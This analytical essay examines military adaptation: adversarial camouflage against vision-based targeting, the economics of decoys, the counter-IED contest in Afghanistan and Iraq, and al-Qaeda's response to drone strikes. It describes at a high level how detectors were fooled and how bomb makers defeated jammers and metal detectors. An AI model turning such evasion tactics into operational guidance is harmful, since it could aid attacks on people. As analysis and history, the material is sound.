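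An object that looks unlike the training pictures can get a low score even if any person would recognise it, a problem called distributional shift. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately causes an error by using the mathematics of the model, or of a similar one, to calculate a pattern that shifts the score in the wrong direction. In one demonstration, researchers 3D-printed a turtle with a surface pattern that made a program label it a rifle.

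In the best-known military example of distributional shift, Marines evaded a detection system without using any mathematics. Paul Scharre's *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) describes the test, and Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* summarises his account. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, was building a system to detect people approaching a squad. For six days, Marines walked around in front of it to provide training data. On the seventh, eight Marines tried to reach the sensor undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one held a stripped fir tree in front of him. The system had learned to detect people walking, and none of these tactics looked like that.

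A human guard would have caught most of them. But this was a prototype with six days of data from one squad, and Scharre said the result did not indicate what the technology could do by 2023. The test probably still shows that people who can experiment on a detector find its gaps quickly. In war they would seldom get such clear feedback, because a crew that guesses wrong may be killed before it can report what happened.

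### From the laboratory to a Jeep

In the RAND study *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues (2022) examined whether the more mathematical methods could hide a military target. In computer tests, these methods cut a simple classifier's accuracy from 73 percent on ordinary test pictures to 8 percent when the attackers knew everything about it, and to 18 percent when they knew neither its design nor its training data.

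The researchers then attached printed patterns to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. In digital trials, such patterns had cut detection almost to zero. In the drone footage, they made the software mistake the Jeep for two objects at about 100 feet. At greater heights, the patterns stopped working because the camera could no longer resolve them. The researchers thought a pattern would have to be at least as large as a football field to work against a distant surveillance aircraft.

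They also calculated that a pattern with a 99 percent success rate would still let the software identify a moving vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough to track it. This looks too optimistic for the side doing the watching. The figure fits video at 30 frames a second if each frame is an independent chance to identify the vehicle, but successive frames look almost identical, so the failures would probably come in long runs. The altitude result is sounder, though less reassuring for anyone using a small attack drone that searches from low altitude.

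Simple methods often did as well as sophisticated ones. In a test on voice recognition, slightly degrading the sound did more harm than a carefully calculated attack. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly says that the academic work may fail in real situations, and that attackers who already have access to a computer system can often do more by ordinary hacking.

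Zhang and colleagues tested only concealment and left decoys to future work. That is a large gap because both tactics exploit the same threshold, and adjusting it to counter one makes the other more effective. If an army lowers the threshold so that its weapons will attack oddly painted trucks, they will also attack more dummies and more civilian vehicles. De Cubber made a related point about training, that software trained on military buses should not extend the label to school buses.

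### Striped trucks

In late May 2026, pictures appeared of Russian army trucks painted in white stripes or swirls. Ukraine was then attacking Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front with drones including the American-made Hornet. Russia had tried something similar in 2023, when it laid tyres on the wings of parked bombers. An American official later said that the tyres made it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise an aircraft.

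Todd Humphreys, an engineer at the University of Texas, thinks the stripes may work better than many people realise, because striped trucks are unlikely to appear in training data. Newdick (2026) cautions in *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* that the paint makes a truck far more conspicuous to people, so it helps only where Ukrainians are unlikely to look. Newdick also suggests that a drone could learn to look for the stripes, since nothing else on the battlefield looks like them.

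It is unclear whether the paint has saved any trucks. The best evidence would be the hit rates for striped and plain trucks on the same roads, which Ukraine has little reason to publish. An official of Brave1, a Ukrainian defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that Russia was continuously testing new camouflage, that Ukraine was continuously adapting, and that a human authorised every strike. Meduza's *How drones came to decide the war in Ukraine* (2026) also reports that every drone still needs at least one operator. That is hard to reconcile with Ukrainian intelligence's description of the V2U, but it is probably true of most drones. The stripes are therefore mainly evidence about software that suggests targets to people, and the disguise fails if an operator sees the truck.

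The usual response to such tricks is to retrain the software on the new appearance. In the RAND study, small metal reflectors on vehicles in simulated radar images cut the software's accuracy score from 57 to 32 percent. Retraining on images that included the reflectors brought it back to 56. Humphreys expects any one paint scheme to work only briefly for the same reason, though retraining might take thousands of pictures, and the Russians could then repaint. An army can generate many of those pictures by computer. Models trained on a much wider range of images would probably handle stripes better from the start, if a cheap drone can carry the computing power to run them.

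Retraining begins only after someone notices the trick. Zhang and colleagues estimated that an army could develop a fix in days to weeks and distribute a software update in hours. They gave no fixed time for detecting the deception, because they thought detection would depend partly on luck. Striped trucks are easy to notice, and pictures of them were on social media within days, but a good dummy may go unnoticed for months.

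The other common response is to combine sensors. Paint that confuses an ordinary camera may do little against an infrared one, and a printed pattern does nothing against radar. An analyst quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) says the result depends on how drones combine cameras with thermal sensors, and on whether the paint also reduces the vehicle's heat. But several sensors can fail together. Zhang and colleagues point to the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. It had cameras, radar and laser sensors, but its software reclassified the pedestrian at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movement. Extra sensors also make each weapon more expensive, which matters because the other way to beat decoys is to have enough weapons to hit everything.

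Fooling the software is only part of the task, because people still decide where to send the weapons. Ryan and Singer (2025), in *The Future of Deception in War*, note that in American doctrine the target of deception is the enemy's decision-maker, and sensors are normally just a way to reach that person. Maurin (2026), in *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare*, describes making a fake radio call from a command post at Pokrovsk, Ukraine, in January 2025 because the Russians were listening. A similar trick could lead a commander to send a whole flight of autonomous weapons to search the wrong valley.

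### When a decoy pays for itself

Suppose a weaker army has ten trucks within range of an attacker. Each truck is worth $50,000, and the army can build a passable dummy for $2,000 (both prices are invented). An attack drone costs $6,000, the reported price of a Hornet. For simplicity, every drone hits a different target, and the software cannot tell dummies from trucks.

If the attacker has only ten drones, an army without dummies loses all ten trucks. Adding ten dummies spreads the drones over 20 objects, so they destroy five trucks on average, and $20,000 of dummies saves $250,000 of trucks. Even if the software rejects nine of the ten dummies, the attacker has ten drones for 11 apparent trucks. The remaining dummy then saves about 0.9 of a truck on average, or about $45,000, which is more than twice the cost of all ten dummies.

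If the attacker can buy as many drones as it likes, it can hit all 20 objects. The ten dummies then add $60,000 to its spending on drones, three times what the army paid for the dummies. The cost-exchange ratio favours the army, but the army still loses every truck.

Dummies could then save the trucks only by making the attack a bad bargain. With *n* dummies, the chance that a drone hits a real truck is 10/(10 + *n*). The attacker breaks even when the average value it destroys equals the price of a drone, ignoring the small value of the dummies:

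$$50{,}000 \times \frac{10}{10+n} = 6{,}000$$

This gives *n* ≈ 73.3, so the army needs 74 dummies, at a cost of $148,000. If the attacker used $24,000 guided bombs instead, 11 dummies for $22,000 would be enough. That is roughly the price implied by Lambeth's *NATO's Air War for Kosovo* (2001), which reckons that one cruise missile, at up to $1.5 million, cost as much as 62 satellite-guided bombs. (The price of the bomb leaves out the aircraft and its crew.)

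Better recognition software further increases the number of dummies the army needs. If the software rejects half of them, the army needs about 150 against the drones, at a cost of roughly $300,000. If it rejects nine in ten, the army needs more than 730, at a cost of nearly $1.5 million, or three times the value of the trucks it is trying to protect.

A decoy's value depends heavily on whether the attacker is short of weapons. An attacker with a large stock of drones may still have few that can reach a particular target, which helps explain why a dummy F-16 was worth placing at a Ukrainian airfield 200 kilometres from the front, where a Russian drone hit it in January 2026. An attacker will gladly use a cheap drone for even a small chance of destroying a real fighter jet, so no realistic number of dummies would deter it, but they can still absorb the few drones that get that far.

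Modern War Institute's *False Targets, Real Survivability* argues for "good enough" dummies over perfect ones, and the example supports this while weapons are scarce. Once weapons are plentiful, a dummy that also gives off heat may be worth its extra cost, provided it costs much less than a truck. A stronger side can use the same methods, and a rich army can afford more dummies than a poor one. Trevithick's *Drones Are Creating New Opportunities For The U.S. Army To Deceive* (2026) reports that deception is becoming a primary task for the US Army's own drones.

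## Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan: how fast insurgents adapted

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan fought the US-led coalitions largely with homemade roadside bombs, or improvised explosive devices (IEDs). Shell (2017), a US Navy bomb-disposal officer, writes in *How the IED Won* that the bombs killed more than 3,500 Americans, accounting for 60 percent of American deaths in Iraq and half of those in Afghanistan. Here the stronger side had to counter the weaker side's weapon, and the United States spent tens of billions of dollars on countermeasures. Its forces kept records of the bombs they found or hit, so researchers can measure what the countermeasures achieved.

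### Measure and countermeasure

In 2006 the Pentagon set up the Joint IED Defeat Organization (JIEDDO) to run the counter-bomb effort. *Insurgent Learning* (Trebbi, Weese and colleagues, 2017) puts American spending on research and development against the bombs at roughly $4 billion a year, and describes several rounds of the contest between insurgents and the counter-bomb effort.

Some early bombs exploded on a signal from a two-way radio or a garage-door opener. JIEDDO spent $2.3 billion on a jammer that blocked such signals, and the insurgents switched to other triggers that cost about the same. A pressure plate, for instance, is triggered by the vehicle's weight and needs no signal. The coalition pushed rollers ahead of its vehicles to set off the plates early, and bomb makers rearranged their devices so the explosion still hit the vehicle. When the coalition handed out many metal detectors,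 the Taliban, the main armed group in Afghanistan, made bombs with little or no metal. In 2010 the coalition brought in ground-penetrating radar to find those bombs.

Insurgents also adapted to better armour. From 2007 the United States allocated $50 billion to bomb-resistant vehicles for both wars. The Nyala, an armoured vehicle that Canadian troops used in Afghanistan, at first withstood the Taliban's usual mines, so the Taliban used larger charges.

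The insurgents' responses were usually much cheaper than the measures against their bombs. Shell compares a $265 bomb with the $525,000 armoured vehicle it could disable, and notes that bombs got cheaper during the wars while armour, jammers and detectors got more expensive. War on the Rocks' *Ghosts of the Road* (2025) attributes the insurgents' advantage to how each side learned. Insurgents experimented and changed tactics "seemingly overnight", while most American changes needed contracts, production lines and months of delivery.

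The move away from radio triggers resembles how drone makers now respond to jamming. Kallenborn holds that land mines are very simple autonomous weapons. If so, a bomb with a pressure plate is one too, and replacing a radio trigger with a plate is a way to avoid jamming by making the weapon autonomous. Such a bomb cannot distinguish an army truck from a bus. About 13 percent of the explosions that Trebbi and colleagues studied hit civilians, though the researchers do not say how many of those bombs had pressure plates.

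These stories show only roughly how fast insurgents adapted. Even the best dated, the contest over rollers, can only be placed sometime between 2006 and 2007. The stories also overrepresent responses that worked, so the bomb records are a better test.

### Nine years of bomb records

Trebbi and colleagues used declassified US military records of 94,679 events in Afghanistan from January 2006 to November 2014. A bomb exploded in 36,681 of these events, troops found and cleared a planted bomb in 43,420, and troops found bombs or materials in a cache in 14,578. For explosions, the records also give the type of target and the worst result (no effect, damage, injury or death).

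Spending on countermeasures rose steeply in these years. If the countermeasures worked and the insurgents did not adapt, a shrinking share of bombs should have exploded, and a shrinking share of explosions should have hurt anyone. To test the first of these, Trebbi and colleagues fitted an equation of this form to the individual bombs:

$$\Pr(\text{bomb explodes}) = \beta T + a_g + s_m$$

Here *T* is the number of years since the start of 2006. The term *a* sets a separate baseline for each square of a map grid, and *s* does so for each month of the year. The monthly term is needed because bombs were less effective every winter, when the most skilled bomb makers left for Pakistan. Successful countermeasures would make β negative. The estimates of β were between 0.002 and 0.004, a rise of less than half a percentage point a year, and were statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a logit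 model, a common alternative for yes-or-no outcomes, the rise was statistically significant but still small, equivalent to an increase from 37 percent in 2006 to 40 percent in 2014.

They also calculated weekly rates for each district and estimated a trend in them. The changes below are the weekly trends multiplied by the length of the period.

| Outcome | Average rate | Change over the period (percentage points) | 95 percent range |
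|---|---|---|---|
| Bombs that exploded | 50% | +2 | −2 to +5 |
| Explosions that killed or injured coalition troops | 30% | +1 | −6 to +9 |
| Explosions that killed or injured Afghan forces | 55% | +25 | +18 to +32 |

(The averages are across districts and weeks, so a quiet district counts as much as a busy one.)

The first row is fairly strong evidence that the coalition got no better at stopping bombs from exploding. The second row is weaker evidence than the phrase "no change" suggests, because the range includes a drop of about a fifth in the coalition's casualty rate.

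The 25-point rise for Afghan forces is large, though Trebbi and colleagues call it marginal. Part of it probably reflects a change in which Afghan units were fighting. Early on, coalition advisers and their equipment accompanied many Afghan army units, and about half of the explosions that hit those units caused casualties. For units without such support, which generally travelled in ordinary pickup trucks, the share was closer to three-quarters, and these units did more of the fighting as the coalition withdrew. When the researchers compared individual explosions by type of unit, the risk still grew for the police, whose equipment changed little, but by less than the rise shown in the table.

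Trebbi, Weese and colleagues (2020) reached the same conclusion in the published article. In the appendix, they repeat the weekly analysis on a larger sample and find almost identical trends. They also consider whether Afghan forces hid some of their casualties, in which case the true rise would have been steeper.

The district of Panjwai, near Kandahar, was an exception. The share of planted bombs that exploded there fell from more than half in 2007 to about a quarter by 2012 or 2013. The coalition had combined its equipment with foot patrols, aid and talks with villagers, and local people eventually turned against the Taliban, which mattered because planted bombs are easy to clear once neighbours point them out. The bombs that did explode were no less dangerous than before, so casualties per explosion would have been a poor measure of who was winning. Trebbi and colleagues chose Panjwai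 because it was a known success, so it is a useful illustration but weak evidence about what caused the decline.

### A model of mutual learning

To explain the flat rates, Trebbi and colleagues built a model in which each side learns from the other's equipment. In any period, the insurgents' chance of success is

$$P = \frac{AC}{AC + DF}$$

where *AC* is their attacking capability and *DF* is the government side's defensive technology. With 2 against 3, the chance is 2/5, or 40 percent. If both sides then improve by half, to 3 against 4.5, it is 3/7.5, which is still 40 percent. Both have spent money and made progress, but someone who only counts explosions would see nothing happen.

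Capabilities change from one period to the next as follows:

$$AC_t = \alpha AC_{t-1} + \gamma DF_{t-1} + I^A_t$$

$$DF_t = \alpha DF_{t-1} + \rho AC_{t-1} + I^G_t$$

A share α of the old capability remains useful, and *I* is new investment by the insurgents (A) or the government side (G). The middle terms represent what each side learns from the other. The insurgents gain γ for each unit of defence the government had in the previous period, for example by watching a roller at work, and the government gains ρ for each unit of the insurgents' earlier capability.

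The researchers solved the model for two periods, with each side dividing a fixed budget *Y* between them in the knowledge that the other side will learn. The insurgents' chance stays constant only if

$$\frac{\rho}{\gamma} = \left(\frac{Y^G}{Y^A}\right)^2$$

The square arises because the richer side puts more equipment on display and has less of its opponent's to study, so it has to learn more from each item to keep the balance unchanged. In the example of 2 against 3, the insurgents have 3 units of defence to learn from and gain 3γ, while the government has 2 units of attack to learn from and gains 2ρ. The balance stays at 2 to 3 only if the gains are in the same ratio, which requires ρ to be 2.25 times γ, and 2.25 is the square of 3/2. (If γ is 0.2 and ρ is 0.45, the gains are 0.6 and 0.9.) *Appendix for Insurgent Learning*, which accompanies the 2020 article, derives the same condition.

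In the model, insurgents who learn faster than the condition allows do worse over time, because both sides plan ahead. The government holds back at first to avoid teaching the insurgents too much, so they do unusually well in the first period. In the second, their chance of success falls to their share of the two sides' combined resources. A flat rate in the model therefore means only that the two learning rates happen to match the balance of resources, and does not prove that insurgents learn quickly.

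Those resources cannot be dollars, either. Trebbi (2019), in *Quantitative Approaches to Violence, Small Wars, and Insurgencies*, contrasts American spending of billions a year with insurgent investment of tens of millions. If the ratio were 100 to 1, the government would have to learn 10,000 times as efficiently to keep the rate flat, and in the second period the insurgents would succeed about 1 percent of the time. But 39 percent of the recorded events were explosions. "Resources" would have to mean something like useful effort, which nobody has measured. The model is useful mainly for showing that the rate can stay constant while both sides change rapidly, but it can't be used to measure how rapidly they changed.

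### The progress curve

Johnson, Carran and colleagues (2011), in *Dynamic Red Queen explains patterns in fatal insurgent attacks*, looked at timing instead. For each province of Afghanistan and Iraq, they listed the days on which insurgents killed at least one coalition soldier and measured the intervals between them. The intervals tended to shrink along a progress curve, a formula that researchers also use for factories and surgical teams that speed up with practice:

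$$\tau_n = \tau_1 n^{-b}$$

The *n*th interval is the first interval multiplied by *n* to the power of minus *b*. If the first interval is 100 days and *b* is 0.5, the fourth is 100/√4, or 50 days, the 25th is 20 days and the 100th is 10 days. The intervals stay the same if *b* is zero and lengthen if it is negative.

Values of *b* varied widely between provinces but centred roughly on 0.5. Johnson and colleagues explain this with a race between a Red Queen (the insurgents) and a Blue King (the coalition). They treat changes in the Queen's lead as coin tosses, since neither side adapts perfectly. After *n* tosses, the typical size of the lead is proportional to the square root of *n*. If deadly days become more frequent in proportion to the lead, *b* is 0.5. If the King did not adapt, the lead would grow steadily and *b* would be 1.

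They also found that provinces with a longer first interval sped up faster, according to the formula *b* = 0.91 log₁₀ τ₁ − 1.25. This let them forecast deadly days years ahead from the first interval alone, and they considered the results surprisingly good. But the formula also implies that every province reaches an interval of about 24 days around its 13th interval, however quickly or slowly the violence began. Lines fitted to scattered points tend to cross near a single point like this when the provinces have similar average intervals, so the fitting itself may produce some of the regularity.

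The work appeared in *Science* in July 2011. According to a news report, *Predicting random violence by mathematics* (2011), the researchers tested their equation on more than 3,000 deadly attacks worldwide, and it closely matched the outcomes. JIEDDO helped pay for the research.

Political scientists were more critical. The Monkey Cage's *The Red Queen Goes to War* (2011) pointed out that the Afghan data covered 440 deadly bombings, while the coalition had recorded at least 21,000 bombs, so about 98 percent were missing. Johnson and colleagues had deliberately left out non-fatal attacks because they happened almost daily and produced no curve. The blog's other objections are harder to answer. The model leaves out civilians, who decide whether to report a bomb, and the researchers did little to test rival explanations.

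Clauset and Gleditsch (2009), in *The developmental dynamics of terrorist organizations*, had already offered a rival explanation, that groups attack more often mostly because they grow. They analysed attacks by 910 groups between 1968 and 2008. The median gap before a group's next attack was 124 days after its first attack, 35 days after its 12th and 21 days after its 25th. An attack attracts recruits, who form new cells that plan attacks at the same time, so a group that doubles in size can attack twice as often even if nobody has learned anything. Such growth should give an exponent of about 1, which is what they estimated across all groups, and they concluded that learning plays a lesser role. Attacks by larger and more experienced groups were no deadlier than others.

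The progress curve is based on deadly days, not on changes in tactics, so it does not measure how fast insurgents adapt. It is compatible with the flat rates in Afghanistan, because insurgents who plant more bombs will kill more often even if each bomb is no more effective. The curve is also unreliable once conditions change, as in Iraq, where the intervals between deadly days began to lengthen around the time of the American troop surge of 2007.

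### Did the countermeasures fail?

In a January 2018 draft, Trebbi and colleagues acknowledged that they had only indirect evidence of insurgent learning. They had tried for more than two years, without success, to get data on the countermeasures declassified. The equipment might have been useless from the start, though they thought this very unlikely given cases like the Nyala.

A more serious alternative explanation is that coalition troops began to take more risks. Shell reports that the surge in Afghanistan, around 2010, put more soldiers on foot among the population, without the protection of armoured vehicles. This greater exposure could have offset the benefit of better equipment, keeping the casualty rate flat even if the Taliban had learned nothing. The Taliban certainly learned something, but that may explain less of the result than the paper's title implies.

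Shell's figures look better for the coalition. In both wars, the share of bombs that troops found and cleared rose from 40 percent in the earliest months to 60 percent by the end of 2011. In Iraq, insurgents at first needed 5 attacks to cause a casualty and later needed 20, a change Shell credits partly to armour and jammers. In Afghanistan, the number of attacks per casualty fell from 14 to 11 through 2010. The rise in the clearance rate is hard to reconcile with the flat detonation rate, but much of it may have come before 2006, when the records used by Trebbi and colleagues begin. Those records also cover attacks on Afghans, which Shell's may not.

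The risk in each encounter fell, at least in Iraq, but protection remained extremely expensive. Twenty bombs at $265 each cost $5,300, about 1 percent of the price of one armoured vehicle. JIEDDO had wanted insurgents to give up the weapon, but they had no financial reason to do so. Shell thinks the larger drops in American casualties had other causes. In Iraq, Sunni tribesmen turned against the insurgency. In Afghanistan, the coalition put local forces in the lead, and bomb attacks on those forces rose by 124 percent in 2012. Moulton (2009) had already warned in *Rethinking IED Strategies* that the coalition could not "out-armor or out-engineer the problem".

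It is much harder to estimate what would have happened without the spending. Trebbi and colleagues made a rough estimate by assuming that the coalition's casualty rate would have risen as fast as that of the Afghan police. On that assumption, the countermeasures prevented 849 attacks from causing casualties. They put the total cost at $80 billion or more, or about $94 million for each of those attacks. Even valuing each casualty at $10 million, they calculated that the benefit was worth only 10 to 15 percent of the money spent, and they stress that these figures are conjectures.

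This estimate probably undervalues the equipment. It is based only on the upward trend for the police and doesn't account for coalition troops being much safer to begin with. About 15,500 of the explosions hit coalition targets, and 30 percent of those caused casualties. If the rate had been 55 percent, as it was for Afghan forces, nearly 3,900 more attacks would have caused casualties. That figure is probably too high, because it attributes the whole difference between the two forces to equipment. The cost per attack is also uncertain, since the $50 billion for vehicles covered Iraq too. Even if the equipment prevented casualties in 3,900 attacks, it would have cost more than $20 million for each one. The countermeasures seem to have saved many soldiers, but only a very rich country could have afforded them.

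### Learning against autonomous weapons

The bomb makers were well placed to learn. They could see whether a bomb had exploded, another one cost little to make, and a failure seldom killed them because they did not have to be nearby. Someone hiding from an autonomous drone may not survive a failure, and if the drone flies past, they can't easily tell whether the camouflage worked or the drone was searching for something else. A group that captured drones could test its ideas on them safely. An army that fights on its opponent's ground and loses many drones there will therefore teach its opponent faster than one that makes occasional raids.

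Delays in building and shipping equipment held JIEDDO back. Software updates would spare the stronger side most of those delays, leaving mainly the time it takes to notice a trick and test a correction. Varying the software between units would also make tricks less reliable, but it would mean more versions to test.

Learning also depends on people and money. The winter dip in Afghanistan suggests that a fairly small number of skilled bomb makers mattered a great deal. *Rebel Capacity, Intelligence Gathering, and Combat Tactics* (Sonin and Wright, 2024) found that Afghan rebels with more resources carried out more operations and improved their tactics through new technology. The paper stresses the role of the spy networks that those resources made possible. A group with money and informants near an airbase would presumably learn how an autonomous weapon behaves sooner than a group without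 them.

The stronger side needs informants too. In Basra in 2006, each additional tip from residents was associated with a 15 percent drop in roadside bombs, according to research summarised in War on the Rocks. In Iraq as a whole, each civilian casualty caused by the coalition was associated with almost one fewer tip a week. Autonomous weapons that kill civilians by mistake could therefore slow the stronger side's learning, even if the weapons keep improving.

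The biggest difference from the bomb war may be which side has the cheap weapon. An army with thousands of inexpensive autonomous drones could try one version after another, as the insurgents did with bombs. Its weaker opponent would have to counter each version, as JIEDDO had to, but without JIEDDO's budget. Drones also search for their targets, whereas a roadside bomb only threatens people who come near it. But some defenses against drones cost almost nothing. Both sides in Ukraine have hung old fishing nets over roads to stop $500 drones. The weaker side can keep up with a richer opponent as long as such defenses work, because a net costs less than a drone. It would fall behind if the only defenses left were radars, lasers or interceptors that it could not afford to replace as often as the other side changed its software.

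## Drone strikes, targeting software and fighters who hide among civilians

In June 2004 the CIA began killing suspected militants with drones in Pakistan's tribal areas, on the Afghan border, where al-Qaeda had taken refuge after the attacks of 11 September 2001. More than 400 strikes followed, and the United States ran a similar campaign in Yemen. These drones were remote-controlled, but like autonomous weapons, they could watch a village for hours and strike without warning. The men targeted left an unusually full record of how they responded.

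### What al-Qaeda changed

When American commandos killed al-Qaeda's leader, Osama bin Laden, in May 2011, they took his files. For *Were Drone Strikes Effective?*, Loidolt (2022) reviewed more than 400 of the Arabic documents, about 250 of them letters to, from or between senior leaders.

For years al-Qaeda's leaders changed little about how they operated, because caution slowed their work. Sheikh Saeed, who managed the group's money, told bin Laden in March 2006 that it was slowing them down. In spring 2008 the leaders were still receiving visitors, including a Taliban delegation and an Al Jazeera journalist. The drone campaign then intensified. Aslam (2014), in *Terrorist Relocation and the Societal Consequences of US Drone Strikes in Pakistan*, reports 36 strikes in 2008, 54 in 2009 and 122 in 2010.

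In April 2010 bin Laden's deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, ordered a halt to meetings. By autumn Attiya Abd al-Rahman, another senior leader, rarely let cars near his location, and only ones that looked local. Some members could not travel by car at all. In October bin Laden told al-Zawahiri to communicate through one or two messengers, even if that delayed the work. After a drone narrowly missed Attiya in early 2011, he warned that his next letters might take two or three months, because "any message and any movement is danger".

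By October 2010 Attiya had also begun sending al-Qaeda's men to Kunar and Nuristan, mountainous provinces of Afghanistan, and in January 2011 bin Laden approved leaving the tribal areas altogether. Some men refused to go because they preferred death to arrest. Their worry was reasonable, since arrests in Pakistan's cities had driven al-Qaeda into the tribal areas. Less than a week before commandos killed him in the town of Abbottabad, where he was hiding, bin Laden replied that American technology could not catch a fighter who made no security mistakes, and told Attiya to move some of the men to city suburbs.

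These precautions delayed a $1 million transfer and the release of a recording by bin Laden, and they kept Attiya from meeting a prospective deputy. Meanwhile the strikes killed specialists faster than al-Qaeda could train new ones, and by late 2010 Attiya had taken on planning attacks abroad himself because he had no one better. But the leaders kept some control, and in May 2010 they sent a German operative with 15 fighters to attack Bagram, the main American airbase in Afghanistan.

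The letters cover only the top of the organisation and stop in May 2011, but field research points the same way. For *The U.S. drone war in Pakistan revisited*, Mir interviewed surviving mid-level members of al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban, an allied group at war with Pakistan's government. They described desertions, constant fear of strikes, and leaders and ordinary fighters who suspected one another of spying for the drones. New recruits were hard to use because any might be an informer. Bin Laden called the tribal areas the "circle of espionage", according to the Washington Institute, and one of his lieutenants wrote a book in 2009 on how to try captured spies.

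Al-Qaeda's branch in Yemen adapted with less apparent damage. *Drone Warfare in Yemen* (Horton, 2017) reports that the group told members to stay off mobile phones, kept each operation separate from the others, loosened its hierarchy, and had an understudy shadow each specialist. Members found phones hard to give up, and drones killed many who were careless. Horton argues that the campaign made the group stronger, partly because the group could offer recruits revenge for relatives killed by drones. That may be true, but the group also gained money, weapons and trained soldiers from the collapse of the Yemeni state, so it is hard to say how much of its growth was due to the drones.

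Mir attributes the difference more to the American side. A drone campaign needs detailed knowledge of the local population and the ability to act on leads quickly. In Pakistan, the CIA had a large drone fleet, nearby bases and covert help from Pakistani intelligence. In Yemen, at least until 2013, surveillance was intermittent, the government was weak and the targeting rules were strict. *What Explains Counterterrorism Effectiveness?* (2018) develops the same argument. Autonomy could speed up the response to leads, since a weapon already overhead can act at once, but it would do much less to provide knowledge of the local population.

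### Did the strikes reduce violence?

Three studies of Pakistan give answers that seem to contradict each other. They also compare different things.

| Study | What it compares | Where it counts attacks | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston and Sarbahi | Weeks with more and fewer strikes | Tribal areas and their surroundings | Fewer attacks in the week of a strike |
| Mir and Moore | Areas with and without drones, over time | Areas under the drone programme | 9 to 13 fewer attacks a month |
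| Rigterink | Strikes that killed a leader and strikes that missed | Worldwide | 48 to 70 percent more attacks in three of the next six months |

Johnston and Sarbahi, in *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* (2016), used weekly data for the seven districts of the tribal areas, called agencies, from January 2007 to September 2011. They estimated

$$y_{it} = \alpha_i + \beta x_{it} + \theta_t + \varepsilon_{it}$$

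where *y* is the number of militant attacks in agency *i* in week *t*, adjusted for population, and *x* is the number of drone strikes. As in the study of Afghan bombs, α and θ set separate baselines, here for each agency and each week. The estimate of β was negative. An agency had 0.88 attacks a week on average and 0.68 in a week with a strike. The estimated number of people killed or wounded fell from 2.77 to 1.73, though Johnston and Sarbahi think this probably overstates the effect.

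The method works if the exact week of a strike is close to random. The researchers argue that it is, because it depends on things like cloud, the supply of drones, and the work schedules of officials who must approve a strike. Cloud is a slightly awkward example because, as they also note, bin Laden advised operatives to stay indoors on clear days. Clear weather over one agency could therefore bring more strikes and fewer attacks in the same week even if no strike deterred anyone. More importantly, the result covers only that week, so it would look the same if fighters had just postponed their attacks until the drones had gone.

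Mir and Moore (2019), in *Drones, Surveillance, and Violence*, studied the whole programme by comparing parts of the tribal areas where American drones could fly with parts where they could not, before and after the programme expanded. Areas where drones flew had fewer attacks and 51 to 86 fewer casualties a month. The deaths and damage from the strikes could not explain such a large drop, so Mir and Moore attribute much of it to fear of being hit.

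Their estimate could be inflated because Pakistan's army launched a ground offensive in late 2009 in South Waziristan, one of the most heavily struck agencies, and because fighters moved. If five attacks a month shift from an area with drones to a comparison area without them, the gap between the two areas changes by ten, although the total stays the same.

Rigterink (2020), in *The Wane of Command*, studied what happens after a strike kills a leader. Press-based records listed 137 strikes on named "leaders" between 2004 and 2015, but an independent Stanford University project recognised the target as a leader in only 45 of them. Fifteen of those 45 strikes killed the leader and 30 failed, mostly by luck, for example because he had just left or survived his wounds. Rigterink then compared each group's attacks after successful strikes with its attacks after failed ones.

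Attacks rose significantly in the second, third and sixth months after a hit. In the third month, they were about 70 percent above the average of seven a month after a miss (e^0.533 − 1, based on a coefficient of 0.533 in a logarithmic model). Over 15 months, the average increase was 17 percent. Rigterink favors loss of control as the explanation. A new leader has less authority and more reason to hide, and ordinary fighters tend to want more violence than their leaders do.

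The result depends on what counts as al-Qaeda. Rigterink includes branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere, which carried out about 98 percent of the attacks attributed to the group. If only the core organisation and its South Asian branch count, the effect disappears. She includes the other branches partly because the core tried to direct them and some of their leaders were in the tribal areas. But the captured letters show that al-Qaeda's leaders had little control over some branches even before going into hiding. The Yemeni branch also grew rapidly during a civil war that had its own causes, in years when drones were killing more leaders. Controls for each month remove worldwide trends, but they may not fully remove a surge in one country.

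Much of the disagreement arises because the studies compare different places and periods. A strike could suppress attacks nearby for a week, and a long campaign could suppress them in Waziristan for years, while the death of a leader led to more attacks elsewhere. Jaeger and Siddique (2011), in *Are Drone Strikes Effective in Afghanistan and Pakistan?*, found that strikes significantly affected militant violence in Pakistan but not in Afghanistan. Rigterink's comparison includes only cases where drones were already operating, so it cannot show what would have happened without them.

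Findings on the effect of killing leaders still conflict. Johnston and Sarbahi found that a leader's death was associated with fewer attacks, while Rigterink found that it was associated with more. Their study covers one week and uses a broad, press-based definition of a leader, while hers covers six months and uses a narrow one, but these differences may not fully explain the conflicting results. There is fairly good evidence that drones suppressed violence near where they flew, but the evidence on leaders is much weaker.

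### Into the cities

A crowded city offers the best cover from drones for fighters who leave a watched valley. Aslam traced many of them to Karachi, which has the world's largest population of Pashtuns, the ethnic group of most Pakistani Taliban. One Taliban source described groups of 20 to 25 men who came for a month's rest and medical care while others took their place at the front. Police believed up to a third of the city's bank robberies over two or three years helped fund militants.

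Violence in Karachi rose sharply in 2010, the peak year for drone strikes, and Aslam blames the strikes. The timing suggests a link, but army offensives in 2009 had also pushed several hundred thousand people south. Relocation did not always bring violence. In Baluchistan, the province where much of the Taliban leadership was hiding, the newcomers kept quiet for fear of attracting drones.

Gartzke and Walsh (2022) provide stronger evidence in *The drawbacks of drones*. They found that strikes that killed militants led to more attacks on civilians in Pakistani cities and did not reduce attacks on government targets. Johnston and Sarbahi had found no displaced violence, but they looked only within 150 kilometres of a strike, so they would have missed any that moved from Waziristan to Karachi, several hundred kilometres away.

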